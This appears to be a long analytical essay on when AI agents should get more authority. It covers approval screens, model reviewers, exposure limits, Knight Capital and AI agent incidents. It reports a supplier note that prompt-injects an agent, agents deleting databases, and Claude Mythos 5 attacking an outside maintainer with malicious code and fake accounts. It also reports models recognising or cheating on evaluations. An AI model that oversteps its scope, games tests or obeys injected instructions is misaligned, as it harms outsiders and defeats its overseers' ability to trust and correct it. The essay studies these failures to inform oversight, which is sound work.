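Better information helps the reviewer, but it takes more time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note get the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

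Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
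| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by another 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so the arrangement may have made no difference. The study was small and exploratory. Half of the requests were unsafe, presumably far more than in ordinary work, and people may check more carefully when unsafe requests are common.

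Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and each decision took twice as long as with the simplest screen. If the shop's review times increased in the same proportion, reviewing its original four task types would take about 98 minutes an hour instead of 48. Better screens therefore strengthen the case for fewer approvals.

Reviewers may also feel better informed than they are. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and became more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

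### Letting another model review

A model reviewer doesn't get tired, and companies are adopting model reviewers quickly. Claude Code has an auto mode in which a model screens its actions, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making this mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has launched a similar feature. Gomes and McPeak justify it partly by saying that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

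Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case before giving a final answer. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In an early test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic recommended the reviewer over having no approvals, but called it arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

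People seem to miss most dangerous commands when asked to approve them. In Anthropic's later experiment, the model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while testers blocked 143. The model stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped only six that the model had let through, so a tired second reader adds little. Testers caught 5% of the 116 commands the model missed, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. People apparently also found it hard to recognize the commands that the model missed as dangerous.

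The overlap could be greater between two models, especially if one company trained both. Suppose the shop's agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 refunds. If a reviewing model misses 10% of the mistakes at random, two wrong refunds go out. But if half of the mistakes happen because both models misread the policy in the same way, the reviewer approves all ten of those and one of the others, so 11 go out.

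Anthropic's reviewer was a Claude model checking Claude's work, and its early misses give some reason to worry that the two make the same mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the code's history. An overeager agent makes much the same mistake when it proposes such an action. Anthropic's articles do not measure how often the two err together. A shop could reduce the risk by using a reviewer from another developer, or by checking amounts and dates with ordinary software that doesn't interpret anything.

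A reviewing model does not keep the decision with a person, however accurate it is, because it only adds a second automated decision to the first. This may be safer for routine commands, and it leaves people more time for the others. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

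### What European law asks of overseers

For some uses, the law will require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
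- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that sorted job applications for the shop would.

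Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the usual models of oversight assume a system that gives a person one output at a time, and that approving every action of an agent on a long task is impossible. The Article is stricter about what the overseer must be able to do. A reviewer with 1.25 minutes per request and a one-line summary has the right to override the agent, but can hardly interpret its output correctly or know when to use that right.

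## Why speed and volume need limits of their own

A bad refund that a reviewer misses does little harm if someone soon notices and corrects it. The argument for widening an agent's tasks early assumes, as its fourth premise, that errors surface in time. That assumption was reasonable for Herzberg's correspondents, even after supervisors began checking only 10% of experienced staff's letters, but the same check gives far less protection when an agent writes the letters.

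### The arithmetic of exposure

Exposure is the harm an error can do between its start and the moment someone or something stops it. As a rough formula:

exposure = actions per hour × hours until the error stops × harm per action

Suppose the online shop writes to its customers about a new guarantee, and every letter gives the wrong date. An employee checks a random 10% of the letters, each eight working hours after it is sent. On average, the first letter checked is the tenth one sent, whether a person or an agent writes the letters. By the time of that check, a person who writes 20 letters a day has sent about 20 more, and an agent that sends 10,000 an hour has sent 80,000 more. If each wrong letter costs the shop $2 in phone calls and corrections, the person's mistake costs about $60 and the agent's about $160,000.

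The delay causes nearly all the damage. Checking half the letters instead of a tenth would catch the error eight letters earlier on average, which makes no practical difference to the agent's total. The shop would have to stop the agent within 7.2 seconds to limit it to 20 more letters. Even the 10% sample is unrealistic at this volume, because checking 1,000 sampled letters at two minutes each would take 33 hours for every hour the agent runs.

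Rarer errors also do far more harm when the agent makes them, even though they surface much sooner. If only one letter in 100 is wrong, about 1,000 letters go out before a faulty one lands in the sample. The person takes 50 working days to send that many and the agent takes six minutes, and each has sent about ten wrong letters by then. During the eight-hour wait, the agent sends another 800 wrong letters, while the person will probably send none.

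The formula treats harm per action as constant, but it often varies. A second command to delete a database does no further harm if the first one worked, but thousands of confused customers may jam the shop's phone lines. High volume can also shorten the delay, since some of those customers will probably call before the checker opens a letter.

If the refund agent misreads the policy and pays 100 wrong $50 refunds an hour for an eight-hour day, the shop can lose $40,000. If the agent then takes on clothing refunds and its workload doubles, the possible loss rises to $80,000. A horizontal expansion can therefore raise exposure even when the agent's authority over each refund stays the same.

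### Jaques's time-span of discretion

Elliott Jaques, a consultant to the British metal-parts maker Glacier Metals, proposed in the 1950s that time could measure the level of any job. His time-span of discretion is how long someone can work on their own judgment before their manager would notice that it was slightly poor. Laner, Crossman and Baker tried the method in several plants around San Francisco and examined it in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1969).

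Jaques separated the prescribed part of a job, which a manager can check against a definite instruction, from the discretionary part. In one example, a foreman sends a junior operator to buy a special wrench and specifies its size, quality and price. Any departure is easy to detect. If the foreman cannot specify the right wrench, he has to send someone more experienced and rely on that person's choice. Jaques saw no direct way to measure how much judgment a job requires, so he measured how long the judgment goes without review.

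He first looked for review points, the moments when small lapses would have added up enough for the manager to notice them. These were hard to find, and he later used the target completion time of the longest task instead. *Role Complexity and Task Complexity* describes the resulting hierarchy as seven levels of work, with boundaries from three months to 20 years.

Some evidence supports the measure. Time-spans rise with rank, and people whose jobs have similar time-spans name similar sums as fair pay, even if the jobs differ. But Laner and colleagues noted that the agreement about pay was weakest among wage earners, and they distrusted a measure that depends on one extreme task. Jaques credited one plant manager with tasks of up to five years, all in planning and development. In Laner and colleagues' own research, no task in the main business of running a plant lasted more than a year and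 a half.

The measure gives odd results for the letter-writing agent. The later version puts the agent below any human job because it finishes a letter in 0.36 seconds. The original version gives it eight hours, about the same as a clerk whose supervisor checks the work once a day. The shop couldn't tell from either figure that the agent could write 80,000 letters. Time is a fair stand-in for the amount of judgment only if everyone decides at roughly the same speed. People more or less do, but an agent can be thousands of times faster than the person it replaces.

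Jaques's question is still worth asking because it concerns when poor judgment would show, not when someone next checks the work. Laner and colleagues found that managers had trouble telling the two apart. The managers constantly heard about their subordinates' work but much less often used that information to judge the subordinates' decisions. Similarly, someone at the shop could watch a live count of letters all day without learning that the date is wrong.

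Crossman had meanwhile suggested an alternative that suits agents better, the span of resource deployment. This is the total resources, including staff time, equipment and supplies, that a manager lets a subordinate commit before checking how well they have been used. In 1969 it was an idea, not yet a working method. It would be fairly easy to apply to an agent that spends money, because the payment service can add up the total. Exposure differs because it counts harm instead of spending, so it would include deleting a database, which costs almost nothing, but not a correct refund.

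### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of an error doing damage quickly comes from conventional automated trading, not AI. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

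Knight's order router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to trading venues. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped that function once an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody double-checked. When customers' orders reached that server on August 1, the old function kept sending new orders to the market without tracking whether the customers' orders had already been filled.

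The server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. In terms of exposure, this comes to

5.3 million trades an hour × 0.75 hours × $115 per trade ≈ $460 million

Knight lost an average of $115 per trade, an unremarkable amount, but it traded so fast that every minute of delay cost about $10 million. Its own trades also moved prices, a feedback effect that the average doesn't show. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

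Knight had warnings, but they weren't connected to any way of stopping the router. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raised no alarms, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

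Knight's staff first made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The firm had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An earlier mistake might have prompted Knight to write such guidance. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

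### Limits that apply before a trade

The SEC had already adopted a rule meant to prevent this kind of loss. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, dates from November 2010, and its text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). It covers brokers with direct access to stock exchanges and similar markets, and requires controls reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance for all their orders together
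- orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, either one by one or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen them. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Limits on single orders did not protect Knight. It had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but most orders that do damage could pass such a test, and the control did not apply to the 212 orders. A threshold on the total would have been more useful because it would have stopped the router whether the cause was old code, a typing error or a thief. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router. It settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million, in what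 the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, describes in *Market Access Rule* how firms apply such limits. A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block holds it until an employee reviews it. FINRA recommends that employees record why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons. Firms may raise a limit for part of a day, but they should have a process for restoring the original value. Common failings include thresholds that don't fit the firm's business and separate controls that nobody considers together.

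The shop's $50 rule is a soft block on single refunds. To match the other controls, the payment service would have to reject a second refund for the same item and stop paying once the total since the last review reaches, say, $2,000. Most of an agent's actions have no price, though, so the shop would have to limit the number of letters sent or files deleted instead.

### Incidents involving AI agents

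AI agents may already have caused problems through sheer volume. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, disclosed activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes its statement that the traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage about five months earlier, in May. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the agents sent millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia has not established that the agents caused this. A single query to a public database is normally harmless, so checking permission for each query separately would give no reason to refuse any of them.

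A smaller case shows the same weakness in reviewing actions one by one. A startup founder asked one of OpenAI's Dots, agents that can work for hours without supervision, to organize an office move. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026), which cites Business Insider, reports that the agent sent about 300 e-mails in a few days. It confirmed obvious details in separate messages, and the movers complained that they could not keep up with its questions. OpenAI's documentation describes an automatic review of each e-mail's recipient and content. Perhaps nearly all of the 300 e-mails deserved to pass that review, but nobody had limited how many the agent could send to the moving company.

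In other cases, a single fast action was enough to cause harm. In April 2026, an agent working in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database. It found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole account and used it to send a delete command directly to Railway's API.

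A person who deletes a database through Railway's website has 48 hours to undo it. The programming interface, which automated tools use, carried out the delete command immediately. Railway recovered the data and later extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Until then, people had better protection than automated tools, even though people act more slowly. That made some sense when the tools were scripts that engineers had written and tested.

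### Controls and their costs

The table shows the effect of several controls on the shop's letters with the wrong date. Unless noted otherwise, the agent sends 10,000 letters an hour and the check happens after eight hours.

| Control | Wrong letters sent |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80,010 |
| Rate limit of 500 letters an hour | 4,010 |
| Budget of 2,000 letters between reviews | 2,000 |
| Automatic stop within five minutes of the first sampled error | about 840 |
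| Staged release, with a pause for checking after 100 letters | 100 |
| Delayed execution, with letters held for two days | 0 |

A rate limit is simple to enforce and helps most against fast, repetitive errors. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. With a limit of 100 deletions a minute, it would have deleted fewer than 200 in that time. But a rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, where one command did the damage. A limit also slows urgent work. At 500 letters an hour, the shop would need 20 hours to warn 10,000 customers about a dangerous pan. The limit also has to cover all the shop's agents together.

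A cumulative budget caps the total loss however fast the agent works, as long as it resets only after someone has reviewed the work. A $2,000 refund budget that resets every midnight lets an unnoticed error cost $10,000 in five days. But once the budget is spent, valid refunds stop too. One damaged delivery of pans could use it up, and so could a dishonest customer making false claims. Staff will then want to raise the limit, and may forget to lower it again.

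Delaying an action helps only if someone is likely to notice the error during the delay. An owner soon notices a missing database, so a 48-hour delay probably leaves enough time to undo the deletion. A wrong refund looks much like a correct one, so holding it for two days may only annoy the customer. Delays can also conflict with other duties, such as erasing a customer's personal data on request.

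IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually and monitoring them continuously. But a stage can reveal only errors that occur during it. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time from July 27, but the trading program that used it did not start until August 1, so the staged installation gave no warning. Small stages also miss rare errors. If one letter in 100 is wrong and the shop checks 10% of them, it will find no errors in a batch of 100 about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the batch would need about 3,000 letters.

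An automatic stop needs a reliable sign that something is wrong. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those that entered it, and the shop could compare refunds with the returns its warehouse has received. A sensitive trigger produces false alarms, and staff who restart the agent several times a day may stop looking for the cause. A stop can also leave work half finished. If the agent has paid a refund but not recorded it, it might pay the refund again after restarting.

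Making actions reversible reduces the harm from each action rather than the number of actions. A system can move deleted files to a holding area, or keep the old version of a customer's account when an agent changes it. This is often the least intrusive control, because the agent works at full speed unless something goes wrong. It doesn't help with letters already sent or data already leaked. Companies also need to test that they can restore what an agent deletes. A Tom's Hardware article, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server, erasing months of work and leaving the show unable to air.

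### Where speed helps

An agent's speed can also make errors easier to catch. Finding a one-in-100 error requires 3,000 letters, which take the agent 18 minutes and a person 150 working days. A shop that releases those letters as a test batch and waits for the results can learn on the first day about a fault that might take most of a year to find in a person's work, but about 30 of the letters will be wrong.

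Software can also react faster than people. At Knight's average rate of loss, stopping the router after one minute instead of 45 would have saved about $450 million. Companies should therefore be careful about requiring approval for actions that limit damage. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". In the shop, any agent or staff member could be allowed to pause refunds immediately, while resuming them would require a person's agreement. This gives agents some decision authority, but a mistaken pause would mostly make customers wait longer for their money.

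Fast repairs are riskier than fast pauses, as Knight showed when it removed the good code. An automatic rollback should return to a version the company has already tested, not one an agent picks during the emergency. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse. Although he offers no measurements, this tendency is a good reason to put the stop mechanism in separate software that the agent cannot override.

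Pausing an agent can also be unsafe. If the shop uses an agent to block payments with stolen cards, stopping it lets the thieves continue, and delaying each block gives them time to spend the money. The shop would do better to let the agent block suspicious payments immediately and have staff review each block soon afterwards, since they can still release an honest customer's payment.

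## Whether a good record should earn an agent more authority

The fifth premise of the argument for widening an agent's tasks early is that a good record justifies more authority. Suppose the shop's refund agent has proposed 300 refunds above its $50 limit, and staff checked every one and found no mistakes. Raising the limit seems fair, since an employee with the same record would probably get more freedom. But even if the staff missed no mistakes, the shop still has to work out how much it can infer from those refunds about ones that nobody will check.

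### From the best seller to the sales manager

A good record can mislead employers too. According to the Peter Principle, companies keep promoting people who do their jobs well until they reach a job they do badly. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) looked for evidence of this among sales workers at 131 firms. Sales are easy to count, and selling takes different skills from managing other sellers. Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019) reports a sample of 38,843 workers, of whom 1,553 became managers.

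The firms did favor strong sellers. In an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 53,000 workers at 214 firms, someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was 14% more likely to be promoted (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2018). Only about 3% of the workers became managers during the study, so the difference is modest in absolute terms. But strong sellers did not make better managers. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018) reports that outstanding sales before promotion were associated with falling sales among the new manager's subordinates.

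This doesn't mean that selling well makes people manage badly, because firms may have promoted weaker sellers only when they showed other signs of being good managers. The weaker sellers who were promoted would then manage better on average. Benson and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with firms putting sales ahead of other observable characteristics that better predict managerial performance. They allow that this could still benefit firms if the hope of promotion motivates the whole sales force. The shop has no such reason to promote its agent, because the prospect of handling large refunds won't make the agent handle small ones any better.

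The comparison with sales managers fits some grants of authority better than others. Approving another agent's refunds is different work from paying refunds, much as managing is different from selling, so the 300 checked proposals are poor evidence of how the agent would do as an approver. They are fairly good evidence of how it would handle an increase in its limit from $50 to $500, because the work stays largely the same and the agent has already been proposing refunds of that size.

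### What 300 clean refunds can show

Suppose each refund independently has the same probability *p* of being wrong. The chance of 300 correct refunds in a row is then (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

An agent that fails on more than 1% of refunds would complete 300 in a row without a failure less than 5% of the time. For large numbers of refunds, this 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of refunds, so a clean run ten times as long gives a bound one-tenth as high.

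A 1% upper bound on the error rate may be good enough for an employee. Someone who handles 20 refunds a day would be expected to make at most one mistake in a five-day week. With the same bound, an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day could be expected to make up to 100 mistakes a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Expected failures a day at 20 actions | Expected failures a day at 10,000 actions | Time to check the trials at two minutes each |
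| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | up to 0.2 | up to 100 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 0.02 | up to 10 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 0.002 | up to 1 | 1,000 hours |

The agent can produce 30,000 refunds in three days, but one person would need about six months of full-time work to check them.

The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the true rate could be zero. If the shop initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate after 300 refunds without a mistake is 1/302, or about 0.33%. That is still about 33 wrong refunds a day at the higher volume. Experience with similar agents might justify a lower estimate. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

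How low the failure rate needs to be depends on what the review achieves. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one refund, *L* the average loss from a wrong one, and *q* the share of wrong refunds that reviewers catch. Removing the review saves money on average if

*p* × *q* × *L* < *c*

Suppose a review costs $1 in staff time and a wrong refund costs $200. If reviewers catch every mistake, removing the review saves money only if the agent's failure rate is below 0.5%, and the shop would want about 600 refunds without a mistake to be reasonably sure of that. If reviewers catch only half, the failure rate has to be below 1%, and about 300 are enough. Careless reviewers make it easier to justify removing the review because the shop gives up less protection, though the shop could also respond by improving the review. The formula uses an average loss, so it gives little guidance about mistakes that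 are very rare and very expensive.

### Three ways the calculation fails

The calculation is valid only if future refunds resemble past ones. If the 300 refunds were all for pans, they provide little evidence about refunds for clothes. Conditions can also change without any decision by the shop, for example when a supplier ships a faulty batch or a holiday brings in customers who bought gifts.

Attackers are a more serious problem, because they choose which cases the agent sees. Suppose the agent wrongly approves one unusual kind of claim, which honest customers make once in 100,000 requests. A record of 30,000 clean refunds would probably not reveal the fault. But a thief who discovers it can submit only claims of that kind, and the agent will approve every one. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 also gives thieves more reason to look for such faults than they had while the agent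 was building its record.

Errors may also depend on one another. Imagine that the 300 refunds covered only ten products, and that the agent handles every refund for a given product in the same way. The shop then has ten independent trials instead of 300, and the upper bound becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the agent could be mishandling up to 26% of all products. Most real records are equivalent to between ten and 300 independent trials, and the shop can get closer to 300 by checking a more varied sample.

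### One fault in every copy

Employees' errors are partly independent because people differ. Suppose a shop has 50 clerks, each with an independent 1% chance of misreading a new refund rule. On average, 0.5 clerks misread it, and the chance that five or more do is about one in 7,000. If the shop instead uses 50 copies of an agent, all running the same model on the same instructions, the average is the same. But if one copy misreads the rule, the others probably will too, so there is roughly a 1% chance that all 50 are wrong at once. Real clerks' errors are less independent than this example assumes, since clerks may share a training manual or ask one another for advice.

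Copies also have the advantage that the shop can combine the records of all 50, because they are the same model, whereas one clerk's good record proves little about another clerk. The shop therefore learns about its agents faster, but it stands to lose more if it judges them wrongly.

Hostile text adds to the risk from copies. A swindler can fool a clerk too, but the clerk may be suspicious the second time, and colleagues may hear about it. A message that redirects one copy of an agent may work on every other copy until someone changes the model or the software around it. Even a spotless record provides no protection, because a hijacked agent uses the permissions earned by its good work to pursue the attacker's goal.

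### When an update replaces the model

An employee who earns more freedom remains the same person, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent without changing the product's name or permissions. The new model may behave very differently.

An extreme example occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. During a hacking exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately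 left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict the model's hacking were off.

Earlier tests had given little reason to expect this. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage of research by four models. But those were different models, and the tests were for a different kind of misconduct.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside an assigned hacking challenge, using 100 simulated scenarios. Each model was given a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. When a model did not try to deliver the code to an outsider, the researchers analyzed its written reasoning.

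| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
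| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |

Mythos 5.1 was a large improvement on Mythos 5, while OpenAI's models got worse from one version to the next. A company that had come to trust GPT-5.5 in this kind of work would have had little basis for trusting GPT-6 Astra. The tests were hacking challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on how far the results apply to other work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is particularly uncertain because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real system.

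GPT-5.5's result is the most relevant to granting authority. The model never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it encountered or expected practical obstacles. Without the table's last column, its result would look as reassuring as Opus 5.5's. More authority tends to remove practical obstacles, so a clean record that depends on an agent's limits is poor evidence of what the agent will do once a company relaxes them.

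Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) raised a similar concern in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden faults are unlikely in the newer ones, though it lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among its limitations. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training (training meant to make a model act as intended). They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight, and Anthropic could veto its publication, although it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

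### Good behavior in tests

Test results are useful only if the agent behaves the same way at work. People behave better when they know someone is watching, but an employer also sees them on ordinary days. Much of the evidence about a model, though, may come from tests it could recognize.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The more recent Claude models did so much more often and misbehaved much less, so the researchers could not tell whether these models were better aligned or just better at recognizing the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

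A model's awareness that it is being tested can make it look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. If it thinks everything around it is simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, is more concerned about a model that can both recognize tests and deceive, because it could appear harmless in the test and behave differently afterwards.

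Training can make test results misleading even if the model doesn't know it is being tested. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to act well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one test. Misbehavior on that test fell, but separate audits showed no corresponding improvement. Kutasov and colleagues called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while doing little to reduce it. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, carried over better to other situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic nonetheless wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

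A good score may also come from cheating. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In one evaluation, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, it found that a model had run code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. The shop could see a milder version if it judged its refund agent by how many complaints it settled, because the agent could achieve an excellent record by paying everyone who complains.

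The shop's own records avoid some of these problems, because an agent has less reason to suspect a test when it deals with real customers. It may still suspect one, since some models state that they are in a simulation even during ordinary use. But a month of checked refunds at the shop is probably better evidence of how the agent handles refunds than a high score on a developer's safety test.

### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

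Herzberg recommended removing some controls while keeping employees accountable for their work, and accountability partly replaces those controls. The stockholder correspondents who signed their own letters could lose a promotion or their colleagues' respect for careless mistakes, so they still had a reason to check their letters after supervisors stopped checking most of them.

An agent faces no comparable sanction. The shop can withdraw its permissions or switch to another model, but this protects the shop without penalizing the agent. Developers do penalize errors during training, which might count as a sanction, but that usually happens before the shop uses the model and does not depend on whether this shop's refunds turn out to be right. An employer can often rely on accountability where a check would be too expensive. A shop that removes a check on its agent has no such substitute unless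 a person or company answers for the results.

Financial regulation already works this way for automated trading. Knight Capital had to pay for what its software did, and a broker's chief executive has to certify the controls.

Within the shop, whoever can change the agent's authority should be accountable for its mistakes. A reviewer with 1.25 minutes for each refund cannot fairly answer for every mistake that gets through. The manager who raised the limit, or added tasks without hiring another reviewer, could have chosen otherwise. If customer service gets the credit for faster refunds while the finance department bears the loss from wrong ones, customer service will want a higher limit than the shop as a whole should accept. Charging wrong refunds to the customer service budget would correct this incentive.

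Too much blame also causes problems. A manager who expects punishment for any mistake may keep an approval step that nobody takes seriously, because someone else's signature protects the manager. It would be better to judge the decision to grant authority by what the manager knew at the time, including how many refunds the staff had checked and how varied those refunds were.

Accountability also requires that someone can reconstruct what went wrong. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. The shop may have to bear the loss from a wrong refund in any case, but it needs to know whether its manager ignored a warning or the developer supplied a faulty model. Finding this out may become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that allow AI systems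 to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Advantages an employer never had

The comparison with employees so far favors the employees, but it leaves out several things that a company can do only with an agent.

The shop can give the agent exactly the same past refund request a thousand times, or change only the customer's name or tone, and see whether the answer changes. This wouldn't work with a clerk, who would soon remember the case. Before accepting a model update, the shop could also run 30,000 old requests through the new model and compare its answers with the refunds that staff approved.

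AISI used this ability to investigate the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. They let it continue in a simulation and separately asked it about the situation. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but even with all 16 it went on attacking in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

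Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, a company should not give an agent more authority because it answers questions about hypothetical cases well. The experiment revealed the gap by rerunning the same situation dozens of times, which an employer cannot do with an employee.

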